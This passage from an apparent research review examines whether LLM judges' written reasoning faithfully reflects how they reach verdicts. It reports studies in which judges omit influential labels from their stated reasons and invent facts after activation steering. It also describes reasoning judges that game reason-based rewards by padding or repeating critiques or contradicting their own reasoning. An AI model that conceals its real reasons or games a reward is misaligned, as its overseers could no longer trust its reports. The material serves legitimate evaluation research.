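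However, none of these comparisons changes only the share of labels that favor polish. Huang and colleagues did test the effect of label quality by dividing HH-RLHF into four groups, using another reward model's scores to estimate quality. A judge that outputs only a score fell below chance after training on the worst group, while Think-J stayed fairly stable. Reasoning may therefore protect a judge against noisy labels in general. But a reward model biased toward polish would rate labels favoring polish as high quality, so this test can't show whether reasoning protects against them.

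#### What the base model can already do

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce reasoning that the model sometimes produces. If a model rarely counts words correctly, few of its correct verdicts will come from counting. This may be why J1 70B gained four times as much as J1 8B on PPE IFEval. Xu and colleagues make a similar argument for starting J4R from a model that was already a good judge.

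The base model may also explain part of RM-R1's poor result on IF-RewardBench. The version tested was built on a Qwen model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. On FollowBenchEval, a 70B Llama model trained by the same kind of imitation scored 54.6%, compared with 52.2% for the ordinary Llama and 71.7% for R1. The Llama model seems to have gained little of R1's ability to judge constraints. Wen and colleagues didn't test RM-R1's base model, so the effect of judge training on it is unknown.

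#### Criteria without compliance

The criteria are the most visible difference between the designs, but there is little evidence that they matter. In RM-R1's example of a good rubric, for a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, the judge gives 40% of the weight to accuracy, 30% to comprehensiveness, 20% to clarity and 10% to helpfulness. These weights are sensible for a medical question with no other requirements. Chen and colleagues contrast this judge with a version trained only by reinforcement learning, which chose a less accurate list for its organisation and range. That version also criticised the other response for explaining the disease when the user had only asked for symptoms. This criticism was about following the instruction, but it led to the wrong verdict.

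Adding compliance to a weighted rubric wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a judge comparing the lift notices gives compliance 40% of the weight and detail, tone and clarity 20% each. The short notice gets 10 for compliance, 3 for detail, 4 for tone and 9 for clarity, for a total of 7.2. The long notice gets 4 for compliance, but 10, 10 and 9 for the rest, for a total of 7.4. The judge picks the wrong notice even though it detected the breach and gave compliance the most weight.

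J1 comes closest to an experiment on criteria. Whitehouse and colleagues trained the 8B model once with a simple prompt to think before judging and once with a prompt to plan its evaluation first. The two versions scored 48.3% and 50.2% on FollowBenchEval, a difference of four pairs. Neither had a fixed list of criteria, so the result doesn't show what JudgeLRM would gain from adding compliance to its list. It suggests that the wording of the prompt matters much less once the training pairs reward attention to the instruction.

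## Whether the reasoning justifies a preference already formed

An outcome reward depends only on the verdict, so it doesn't train a judge to report what decided that verdict. A judge may form a preference as soon as it has read the two responses and then write a thousand words defending it. More reasoning could help a judge that has overlooked something, but it would only lengthen the defense if the verdict was already settled.

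### Three failures with the same outcome

A judge can choose the long lift notice in three ways. It may miss that the notice has four sentences. It may detect this but give more weight to the apology and the offer of a porter. Or it may favor the longer notice from the start and then write reasons that support it.

| Failure | Likely trace | Experiment that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge misses the breach | Ignores the two-sentence limit, or states it and miscounts | Tell the judge that the notice has four sentences. Its verdict should change. |
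| Other merits outweigh the breach | States the breach, then calls it minor beside the warmth and detail | Tell the judge the same thing. Its verdict should stay the same until the extra merits are gone. |
| The preference comes first | Praises whatever the preferred notice offers, and may excuse or miscount the sentences | Replace the reasoning with a sound argument for the short notice. The verdict should stay the same. |

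These failures can occur together. A judge may prefer the long notice early on because it has missed the breach, so no single experiment will distinguish them in every case. An early preference also isn't always a fault. A judge might detect immediately that one response answers the wrong question, correctly choose the other, and only then explain why.

Qwen3 4B gave different verdicts with and without reasoning on about 26% of the Chat Hard pairs. Except where the difference was due to chance, the reasoning did more than defend the verdict the model would have given anyway, which limits how much rationalization can explain. On the remaining pairs, the verdicts could match because the reasoning rationalized a first impression or because it checked a correct one and confirmed it. When both verdicts were wrong, we can't tell from them alone whether the reasoning rationalized the error or checked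 for it and missed it.

### Attempts to classify judges' mistakes

No study appears to have sorted judges' traces on off-instruction pairs into these three failures. The closest is *CompliBench* (2026), which tests whether judges can spot where a dialogue system breaks its guidelines. The researchers classified judges' errors by hand into eight types. In one set of 208 errors, 119 came from picking the wrong guideline or the wrong stage of the conversation, 25 from a logical slip in the judge's reasoning, and 19 from overlooking key evidence. At most three came from accepting a clear violation as compliant.

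Most of these judges' errors therefore came from looking at the wrong rule. But the judges had no second, more attractive response to compare, so little could have outweighed a breach, and the scheme has no category for errors where something did. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) has a similar limitation. It uses screenshots and the judges' reasoning to sort phone-agent runs that at least four of five judging methods got wrong into seven causes. Those judges decide whether an agent completed a task, not which of two texts is better.

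*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) studies models whose answers change because of a bias in the prompt. Researchers could adapt its scheme, in which GPT-4.1 labels each trace by whether the model relied on the biasing feature, mentioned it but discarded it, or did not mention it. Some traces show the model reasoning accurately towards the right answer and then giving a different one. According to the paper, these are more revealing than a smooth rationalization, because anyone who reads the trace can see the contradiction.

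For an off-instruction pair, the same labels could apply to the breach. In its trace, the judge might rely on the breach, dismiss it, omit it, or argue for the compliant response and then choose the other. The labels would describe what the judge wrote, which may not be what caused its verdict. On IF-RewardBench, Gemini-3-Flash recognised the conflicting rules but still chose the less compliant response as more useful. Other merits seemed to outweigh the breach, but the model could equally have preferred that response from the start and cited its usefulness as a justification.

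### What a trace can hide

A judge may detect a breach without mentioning it in its rationale. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of judges that review agents' actions, searched the judges' rationales for keywords and warned that a rationale is not a record of what the judge attended to.

A trace can also contain a calculation that the model built to fit its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a prompt that hinted that the answer to a problem was 4. The model wrote an intermediate value of 0.8, which led to 4, but analysis of its internals showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. In another example, a model calculated the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning the change. A careful reader could catch the change from 16 to 13, but not the backwards reasoning. Similarly, a judge that already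 favored the long lift notice might miscount its sentences, and the miscount would look like an honest mistake in the trace.

The evidence on whether reasoning models are more candid is mixed. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews earlier work in which reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning relied on hints but mentioned them less than 20% of the time, though they were still more faithful than models without such training. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison that found QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking substantially more faithful than their non-reasoning counterparts. That comparison used only multiple-choice exam questions with hints that invited the model to flatter the user. QwQ-32B and R1 are also the two reasoning judges that lost the most on BiasBench, so being more open about hints evidently doesn't make a judge resistant to polish.

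Models also often keep reasoning after they have settled on an answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when nine open models formed an answer internally with when their traces stated it. The two often differed, and this continued reasoning was the most common cause. In a comparison of Qwen2.5 models with DeepSeek-R1 counterparts, reasoning training changed the kind of mismatch more than the overall amount.

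Still, some traces are more trustworthy than others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. If a judge has to count words to tell whether a response has 180 or 220, the count probably affects its verdict, whereas it can notice that a response sounds warm without a long trace.

### Changing a label and leaving the texts alone

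One way to detect when a judge gives false reasons is to change something it would be unlikely to cite. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) added to the prompt an invented sentence about each response, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)" or a claim that it dated from 1950. They then swapped these labels without changing the responses. The judge returned its choice and a short reason.

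The experiment used 100 pairs of explanations from ELI5, a set of answers to Reddit questions, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first response 72% of the time when it had the newer date and 42% when it had the older one, a shift of 30 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted by 16 points, from 58% to 42%. On the stories, GPT-4o shifted by 16 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 4.

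Authorship labels also affected which response the judges chose. On ELI5, GPT-4o chose the first response 62% of the time when it was labelled as an expert's and the second as from an unknown source, and 44% when the labels were reversed. On stories, Gemini's choices shifted by 22 points towards the story labelled as human-written over the one labelled as LLM-written.

These shifts are net changes, so they give the minimum number of verdicts the labels affected. A 30-point shift over 100 pairs means at least 30 verdicts changed, and more if some moved in the opposite direction.

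Both judges gave reasons such as clarity, fluency and completeness. None of their reasons mentioned a label, even when a label had changed the verdict.

#### Six judges and six kinds of label

*The Judge Who Never Admits*, from the same research group, extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Verdicts shifted by an average of about 18 points on ELI5 and 23 on LitBench. Judges mentioned the labels in about 10% of their reasons on ELI5 and 2% on LitBench. GPT-4o's shifts for the date labels are identical in the two papers, so the second paper doesn't independently replicate that result.

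The averages hide large differences, as these selected results show:

| Judge | Label | Texts | Verdict shift (points) | Reasons that mention the label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | Date | Stories | 71 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Explanations | 32 | 57 |
| Qwen3-235B | Date | Stories | 29 | 5 |
| Qwen3-235B | Education | Stories | 74 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Education | Stories | 35 | 6.5 |
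| Qwen3-235B | Ethnicity | Explanations | −3 | 46 |

The paper's title overstates its findings, since most of Qwen3-235B's reasons on ELI5 cited the date and 76% cited the author's education. But its reasons cited the date far less often when it judged stories, even though the date affected its verdicts almost as much. A judge may therefore cite an influence on one task and omit the same influence on another.

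The ethnicity result shows the opposite problem. The label appeared in 46% of Qwen3-235B's reasons, yet the verdicts hardly changed. The acknowledgement rate can therefore overstate or understate how much a label affects the verdicts. It also covers all verdicts, including those the label didn't affect. This doesn't matter when the rate is zero, but a rate of 57% doesn't show whether the reasons mentioned the date in the cases where it was decisive.

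Some of these labels have some relevance. A reader might reasonably trust a scientific explanation from 2025 more than one from 1950, or an expert more than an unknown author. That could justify some of the changes in verdict on ELI5, but it doesn't justify leaving the label out of the reasons.

#### Reasons written after the verdict

In both papers, the prompt asks the judge to choose before giving a reason, so the experiments show only that judges give misleading explanations of choices they have already made. They don't show what would happen if judges reasoned at length before choosing.

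They also provide little evidence about reasoning judges. None of the six judges in the larger study was a reasoning model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, in the earlier study, can reason before it answers, but the paper doesn't report whether that feature was on.

#### Labels on summaries of equal quality

Tapwal and colleagues tried to remove differences in quality. For most of their tests, one model wrote two paraphrased summaries of the same document. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties. Five small non-reasoning judges then compared 1,000 pairs without labels, with labels attributing the first summary to an LLM and the second to older summarizing software, and with those labels swapped.

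The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge picked the first summary when it gave a verdict and then a brief explanation.

| Judge | No labels | First labelled "LLM" | Second labelled "LLM" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

All five judges chose the first summary more often when it was labelled as an LLM's work than when there were no labels. They also chose it more often than without labels when the labels were swapped, although a preference for the LLM label should have moved them towards the second summary. The paper describes this result inconsistently, as negligible anchoring in the main text and strong anchoring in the appendix. The labels clearly affected the verdicts, but much of the effect may have been a bias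 towards the first summary whenever labels were present.

Another test supports the same conclusion. The researchers showed judges the swapped labels, collected verdicts, then revealed the original labels and asked again. Mistral 7B changed 76% of its verdicts, even though it had chosen the first summary every time under either set of labels. It may have changed them more because it was told the labels were wrong than because of the new labels themselves.

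The paper also reports that explanations changed a great deal when the labels were added but the verdict stayed the same. Its measure of change is

δ = (1 − cos(x, y)) / 2,

where cos(x, y) is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the two explanations. Identical explanations score 0 and unrelated ones about 0.5. The reported averages of 0.75 to 0.81 imply cosine similarities between −0.50 and −0.62. That is hard to believe for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries, so this figure probably reflects some other calculation.

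In a further test, closer to the question of polish, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, or rewrote it in a more confident tone, without changing its content. When judges gave a verdict and a brief explanation, each change moved between 4% and 11% of verdicts towards the altered summary. When the researchers told them to evaluate accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, padding moved 9% to 14% of verdicts and a confident tone moved 8% to 14%. Judges with explicit criteria were also more likely to praise a padded summary in terms that matched the padding, such as calling it detailed (48% to 70% of explanations, against 30% to 55% without them).

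This seems to support the advocacy prediction, since thinking about criteria made the judges easier to sway. The paper describes the judges as writing notes on each criterion before deciding, but the prompt it prints puts the verdict before the explanation. The criteria may therefore have caused the change without any written reasoning. The effect almost disappeared under a protocol that made judges record evidence before scoring.

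### How polish differs from a label

Judges routinely mention polish in their reasoning, although they rarely mention an irrelevant label. A judge that prefers the long lift notice because it is "more considerate and detailed" has named the qualities that swayed it. If we measured candor by counting how often judges acknowledge what influenced them, this judge would look fully candid, even though it may have formed its preference before its reasons.

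A better sign of rationalization would be a change in the judge's description of the breach. Researchers could write a plain four-sentence version of the long, warm notice and ask a judge to compare each version with the compliant notice. If the judge identifies the extra sentences in the plain version but miscounts or excuses them in the warm one, polish has affected its account of the facts. If it identifies the breach both times but rejects only the plain version, the better explanation is that the warm version's added merits outweighed the breach.

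Zhou and colleagues polished responses in roughly this way, but counted changed verdicts rather than comparing what the judges wrote about compliance. The nearest example is o4-mini's changing account of the "period attire" in Multi-Crit, but there the question changed while the polish stayed the same.

### Answers that exist before the reasoning

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) takes a more direct approach by looking for the answer inside the model before it writes anything. The paper tests five Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism, whether a statement about sports is plausible, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a conclusion follows from given premises.

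The researchers recorded each model's activations at the last token before its reasoning began. On 500 training questions per task, they averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and subtracted the average for those it answered "no":

w = μ_yes − μ_no.

The score for a new question is the cosine similarity between w and the model's activations on that question. If questions that the model will answer "yes" consistently score higher than those it will answer "no", the activations already contain information about its final answer. The measure of success is the probability that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

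Scores were at least 0.988 on anachronisms and social acceptability, and between 0.81 and 0.96 on sports. They were lower on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88), where reasoning helped the models most. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6% on deduction, but only from 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms. Presumably a model can recognise that an iPhone at Iwo Jima is an anachronism as soon as it reads the sentence, but has to work through the order of several objects.

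The models' answers also rarely depended on the reasoning they had written. When the researchers replaced it with an ellipsis and asked for the answer, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But reasoning could still change an answer. When they replaced it with a subtly wrong version that implied the opposite answer, every model changed at least half of its answers on the anachronisms task, and two changed 78%.

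#### Pushing the model towards the wrong answer

The ability to predict an answer doesn't prove that the model has made a decision. A question's wording may activate a concept such as "impossible", and that concept may predict the answer without yet determining it. So Cox and colleagues also added a multiple of w to the activations while the model wrote:

x′ = x + αw.

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative α pushes it towards "no". These pushes changed answers more often than equally large pushes in an unrelated direction, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models.

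Some models then invented facts to support the new answer. One wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which made an implausible sports sentence seem plausible. Others stated the facts correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. One noted that limes were the cheapest fruit, then answered that "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

If nobody had intervened on the model, the first kind of trace would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary mistake. A judge's preference could produce a similar trace, with a false sentence count or a requirement the user never set. But the researchers intervened throughout the answer, including at the tokens that stated the conclusion, so some changes may come from forcing the conclusion directly rather than from an early belief that shaped the reasoning.

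#### What this suggests about judges

The results were much weaker for gpt-oss-20b, the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested. Its final answer was harder to predict before it began reasoning on three of the four tasks, although the prediction score on anachronisms was still above 0.9. Pushing its activations had almost no effect on its answers, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out more of the answer while reasoning. If that holds for judging, a reasoning judge should be less likely to just defend its first preference.

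None of the models judged responses, and a short question about sports differs greatly from a comparison of two long texts, so the contrast between tasks is probably a better guide to how judges behave than the individual scores. Recognising that one response is longer, warmer or better formatted should resemble spotting an anachronism, so a judge could form that preference before it reasons. Checking a word limit or several linked requirements should be more like logical deduction.

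This would also fit the pattern in which reasoning helps weaker judges most on LLMBar. Qwen3 4B's large gain suggests that its verdict often depends on the reasoning. When a strong judge does nearly as well without reasoning, its choice may already be settled before the reasoning starts. If so, the traces of the highest-scoring judges could also be the least informative about how those judges decided.

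The experiment with misleading reasoning showed that models can have an early answer and still follow an argument against it, which bears on both forms of the advocacy prediction. A judge that initially preferred the long notice could therefore reach the correct verdict after counting the sentences correctly, while writing a paragraph about warmth and detail could lead another judge to abandon a correct initial preference. Researchers could measure both kinds of change by decoding a reasoning judge's preference before it writes and comparing that with its final verdict. No study appears to have done this on off-instruction pairs.

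### Information that the verdict misses

Mukherjee and Sitaram examined the internals of judges on LLMBar, but they did not do so before a period of reasoning. They tested 50 open models on the adversarial pairs and averaged each judge's verdict over both orders of the responses. The verdicts agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, worse than guessing, and 72% of the judges scored below 50%. The median score on an easier set was 89%, so the typical judge was capable of judging.

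They then trained a probe, a small classifier, on each judge's activations at the point where it gives its verdict, leaving the judge unchanged. The probe learned from human labels on some of the pairs and correctly predicted the better response in 84.6% of the rest.

That number is less impressive than it looks, because a probe could do nearly as well on LLMBar just by reading length from the activations. The researchers therefore measured nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, and removed what these features could predict. In simplified form, they wrote the activations h as

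h = Bs + r,

where s is the list of surface features, B is a set of fitted weights and r is the remainder. They trained a new probe on r alone.

| What predicts the better response | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| The judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders | 45.6 |
| Always choosing the shorter response | 79.9 |
| Probe on activations | 84.6 |
| Probe after removing surface features | 68.6 |
| The same probe, trained on shuffled labels | 50.7 |

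The 68.6% figure matters most because it shows that the activations contain information about the better response beyond those nine features. On pairs balanced for length, a probe scored 68.4% and the verdicts scored 48.2%, which supports the same conclusion.

The correction could remove too little or too much. Tone and concrete detail may still have helped the probe if the nine features didn't capture them. But compliant responses in LLMBar tend to be shorter, so removing everything that length predicts probably also removes some information about compliance.

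#### Recoverable does not mean used

The probe doesn't show that the judges noticed the breach and then chose the polished response anyway. A model's activations represent many properties of the texts it has read, including their subjects and vocabulary. A probe trained on human labels could learn that a response is more likely to be the worse one if its subject doesn't match the instruction's. The judge may never have compared the two subjects itself, or may have done so without the result affecting its verdict.

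Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims: that information is present in the activations, that changing the activations changes the verdict, and that the judge used this information to decide. They support the first with probes. For the second, they ran each of 41 judges on a pair with the responses swapped, then copied activations from that run into the original one. The copied activations typically began to change the verdict a little over halfway through the model's layers. They don't claim to have shown that the judge used the information to decide.

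Their other results are a reason to be cautious about calling the signal knowledge of compliance. A probe trained on LLMBar fell 29 points short on RewardBench 2, so it hadn't learned a general marker of the better response. When the researchers removed an internal direction associated with length, which is one kind of polish, the judges stopped preferring longer responses, but their agreement with human labels didn't change.

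The probe makes it less likely that the judges lacked the relevant information, but it can't show whether a judge failed to put that information together, gave it too little weight, or had already settled on the other response.

#### Verdicts without written reasoning

Mukherjee and Sitaram read each verdict from the probabilities a model assigned to the possible answers, and they describe no condition in which the judges wrote out their reasoning first. The 50 judges include QwQ-32B and three smaller models that learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, but the test apparently didn't let them reason. Huang and colleagues found that QwQ-32B judged 79.3% of the same pairs correctly when it reasoned first, so the 45.6% average shouldn't be taken as a measure of reasoning judges.

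This study also uses "early" to refer to the model's layers. A verdict that depends on activations halfway through the layers forms early in the computation of a single token, but that doesn't show whether the judge decided before writing a thousand tokens of reasoning. One appendix table does list a figure of about 0.80 for "CoT pre-commit", which might mean that judges usually settle on a verdict before reasoning, but the paper doesn't explain how the researchers measured it.

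The results leave open the possibility that reasoning helps a judge use information that its activations contain but its immediate verdict misses, by writing out the requirement and comparing each response with it. Researchers could test this by finding pairs that a probe gets right but the immediate verdict gets wrong, then letting the same judge reason about them. If reasoning corrects those pairs much more often than pairs the probe also gets wrong, it is probably using information already in the activations. If the judge keeps its wrong verdicts and writes better arguments for them, that would be strong evidence of rationalization.

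## Correct verdicts with wrong reasons, and training on the reasons

A judge that picks the compliant response for the wrong reasons looks reliable until it judges a pair where those reasons favor the noncompliant response.

### An advertisement with a limit of 100

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants powerful ads for a product called Tips. The ads should tell people to play their game in advance to relieve stress, and the prompt sets a "count limit" of 100. Response A has four slogans, each followed by two hashtags. Response B has three slogans with emojis and labels such as "Benefit-focused", under a heading that describes the ads as under 100 characters.

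Human experts preferred B. They said that A never names the product, uses hashtags that don't suit an ad, and breaks the limit. They also said, against B, that it leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 also chose B. o3-mini praised B for labelling its ads "Under 100 Characters", using emojis and separating the options clearly. It criticised A for not mentioning the limit, but didn't check whether either response kept to it. None of its reasons matched the experts' four points. o3's reasons matched three of them: A broke the limit, A omitted the product's name, and B left out "play in advance".

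This breach is easy to miss. The prompt doesn't specify whether the limit applies to words or characters, and the experts assumed characters. All four of A's slogans fit without the hashtags, but three are between 105 and 120 characters long with them. To catch the breach, a judge has to count and decide that hashtags are part of the ad.

Suppose that B keeps its heading, labels and emojis but its slogans run to 130 characters, while A drops its hashtags and stays within the limit. o3's count would favor A, but every reason o3-mini gave would still favor B. If those reasons decided its verdict, o3-mini would now choose a polished response that breaks the instruction, and it got the original pair right only because B's heading happened to be true.

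We can't tell from o3-mini's reasons whether it missed the breach or chose B first and then generated praise to justify it. Both models reason at length before they answer, so long reasoning evidently doesn't guarantee that a judge will check whether a response stays within a limit.

### Measuring whether the reasons match

Wang, Liu and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure called rationale consistency. They started with HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences in which annotators explained their choices. They used GPT-5 to split the explanations for 1,000 pairs into specific points and to drop vague remarks and duplicates. Each pair has three to seven points, averaging 4.4.

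The judge lists five reasons and gives a verdict. Another model then compares its reasons with the human points and gives each possible match (i, j) a score s_ij from 0 to 1. Each human point can match at most one of the judge's reasons, and each reason at most one point. Otherwise a judge could write "B is more accurate" and claim credit for several points at once. For pair k, with n_k human points, the total is that of the best possible matching π:

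S_k = max over π of Σ s_ij, summed over the matches (i, j) in π.

Rationale consistency is the average share of the human points that the judge recovers over N pairs:

RC = (1/N) Σ S_k / n_k.

On the advertisement, o3 scores 3/4 = 0.75 and o3-mini scores 0.

The researchers tested 19 models. o3 and o3-mini chose the right response about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash also had similar accuracy, but Flash's consistency was much lower. Even the best models reached a consistency of only about 0.4.

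That ceiling is hard to interpret without knowing how well a second group of experts would match the first. Some points are matters of taste, and o3 lost a quarter of its score on the advertisement for not objecting to hashtags. The instructions for splitting the explanations also kept only criticisms, so a judge that correctly praises the better response may get no credit for it. The gap between o3 and o3-mini is more informative, because both were scored against the same points. The gap also doesn't seem to depend much on which model does the matching, since the scores hardly changed when the researchers replaced that model with DeepSeek-R1 (R² = 0.983).

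The paper calls the pattern "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model pretending to share its developers' goals. Nothing here shows that o3-mini was pretending, and it may just have skipped the counting.

### Why a two-way choice hides bad reasons

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a correct verdict comes with a critique that misses the main reasons people gave. On HelpSteer3, this happened in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge's. When models solved maths problems, correct answers very rarely came with invalid reasoning.

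In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge calls both responses factually correct and prefers the first for its structure. The human critic also prefers the first, but because the second contains historical errors.

A model that reasons badly about a maths problem will rarely get the right answer, because there are thousands of possible wrong ones. A judge has only two options, so it would be right half the time by guessing.

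A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a judge checks properly on a share q of pairs and is always right when it does. On the rest, it follows some surface cue that picks the right response with probability g. The share of its correct verdicts that come from the cue is

(1 − q)g / (q + (1 − q)g).

Suppose a judge decides for valid reasons in 60% of cases (q = 0.6) and otherwise relies on a cue that is right half the time. The judge is then right 80% of the time, and 25% of its correct verdicts rest on the cue. With the same q, if a bad attempt at a maths problem reaches the correct answer one time in a thousand, less than 0.1% of correct answers come from bad attempts.

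If the cue is polish, and the more polished response is better in 80% of ordinary pairs, the judge's accuracy rises to 92%, but 35% of its correct verdicts rest on polish. On pairs where the more polished response always breaks the instruction, g is zero and the same judge scores 60%. A judge can therefore score well on ordinary comparisons and still have a serious weakness on off-instruction responses.

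#### Thinking and the quality of reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar measurement for models with and without thinking. Gemini 3 Pro wrote or compiled a reference explanation for each pair, then decided whether a judge's reasons captured the explanation's main point. The table gives the share of correct verdicts whose reasons missed that point.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 (%), without → with thinking | RewardBench 2 (%), without → with thinking |
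|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.8 → 34.9 | 27.4 → 19.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.5 → 11.7 | 10.3 → 3.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.7 → 12.5 | 9.4 → 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 → 29.5 | 13.9 → 18.9 |

Thinking improved the reasons of three judges and made DeepSeek's worse. The Qwen and GPT-5 rows compare separately trained models, so thinking may not explain all of the difference. On HelpSteer3, each of the four judges' accuracy changed by less than two points. Thinking therefore improved the reasons more than the verdicts, and most of the benefit would not have shown up in a test that scored only verdicts.

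One weakness is that Gemini 3 Pro both supplied the references and checked the judges' reasons against them. When it was the judge, 5.6% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 failed the check, the lowest figure of any model. Some judges may have scored well because their reasoning resembled Gemini's.

Judges with special training often gave unsound reasons for correct verdicts. On HelpSteer3, the reasons failed the check in 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts and 50.7% of those from an RM-R1 judge built on a distilled DeepSeek model. Qwen3-14B was nearly as accurate as RRM-32B (74.1% and 74.7%), but its reasons failed in 40.0% of its correct verdicts. RRM and RM-R1 judges also did little better than chance on IF-RewardBench.

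A judge's reasons usually support its verdict even when the verdict is wrong. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, found that when verdicts disagreed with human labels, about two-thirds of the rationales still supported the judge's own verdict. To catch these errors, a reader has to compare the reasons with the responses being judged.

### Rewarding the reasons

Wang, Liu and colleagues then trained judges with a hybrid reward that depends on both the reasons and the verdict:

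R = R_rationale × R_outcome.

R_outcome is the usual outcome reward of 1 or 0, and R_rationale is the average precision of the judge's list of reasons. Each reason that matches a human point contributes the share of matching reasons in the list up to and including it, and R_rationale is the sum of these shares divided by the number of human points.

The score therefore depends on the order of the reasons. If the three matching reasons in o3's answer come first, each share is 1 and the score is 3/4 = 0.75. If two vague reasons come first and the matches are in positions 3, 4 and 5, the shares are 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5, and the score falls to about 0.36. A judge that praises formatting first and mentions the broken limit only later thus gets less than half the reward.

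The earlier example of four verdicts on the lift notices illustrates the effect on training. Suppose the correct verdict based on a sentence count gets a rationale score of 0.75 and the correct verdict based on formatting gets 0.

| Verdict | Outcome reward | Advantage | Hybrid reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, counts the sentences | 1 | +1 | 0.75 | +1.73 |
| Correct, cites formatting | 1 | +1 | 0 | −0.58 |
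| Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean hybrid reward is 0.1875 and the standard deviation is about 0.325, so the advantages are (0.75 − 0.1875)/0.325 = +1.73 and (0 − 0.1875)/0.325 = −0.58. Training now discourages the shortcut as strongly as a wrong verdict.

That is harsh if the shortcut was a valid reason that the annotators didn't write down. Wang, Wang and colleagues use a gentler reward. A wrong verdict gets 0, and a correct one gets 1, plus a bonus λ if its critique is close enough to the human one. With λ = 0.5, the four rewards in the example would be 1.5, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages about +1.35, +0.58, −0.96 and −0.96. The judge would still learn to repeat the remark about formatting, but less strongly than the sentence count.

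Both rewards can also train the judge on pairs it always gets right, as long as its reasons vary in quality, which an outcome reward cannot do. But neither helps with pairs where the judge always picks the response that breaks the instructions, because a wrong verdict still earns zero.

#### Ways to cheat

Judges can also learn to game a reward for reasons. When Wang, Wang and colleagues rewarded a judge for recovering a larger share of the points humans had made, it wrote far too many critiques. After they switched to a score that also penalised critiques that matched none of those points, longer training led it to repeat the same critique.

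*RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar method that multiplies a score for the outcome by a score for the reasons. It counts the judge's claims from the top of the list, up to the number of reference points. Without this cap, the judge listed an average of 8.1 differences per pair, compared with 3.3 with it.

When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the judge's reasons, it began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasoning. A judge can evidently write the reasons an expert would give without basing its verdict on them.

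### What happened to the reasons

Three studies compared judges before reinforcement learning, after training on outcomes alone, and after training that also rewarded reasons.

| Study | Measure | Before | Outcome only | Reasons rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Rationale consistency (higher is better) | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| Lai and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | Correct verdicts with unsound reasons (lower is better) | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
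| *RightDiff* | Correct verdicts with unsound reasons (lower is better) | 10.8% | 22.5% | 4.6% |

All three studies used pairs from HelpSteer3. In each, training on outcomes alone made the reasons worse, while accuracy rose slightly in the two that report it on the same pairs. However, Lai and colleagues found almost no change for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on HelpSteer3 (45.8% before training and 44.6% after).

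The improvement in the last column is less surprising because researchers rewarded the judges for matching reference reasons and then measured whether they matched them. The improvement carried over weakly to creative writing, a new subject, where training with the hybrid reward raised rationale consistency from 23.9% to 25.3%. Outcome-only training lowered it to 16.8%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 check each of the judges' reasons for seven kinds of flaw. After outcome-only training, the share of reasons that praised one response without making any comparison rose from 18% to 62%. With the hybrid reward, such reasons almost disappeared. Reasons based only on style also became much more common after outcome-only training, but returned to roughly their original level with the hybrid reward.

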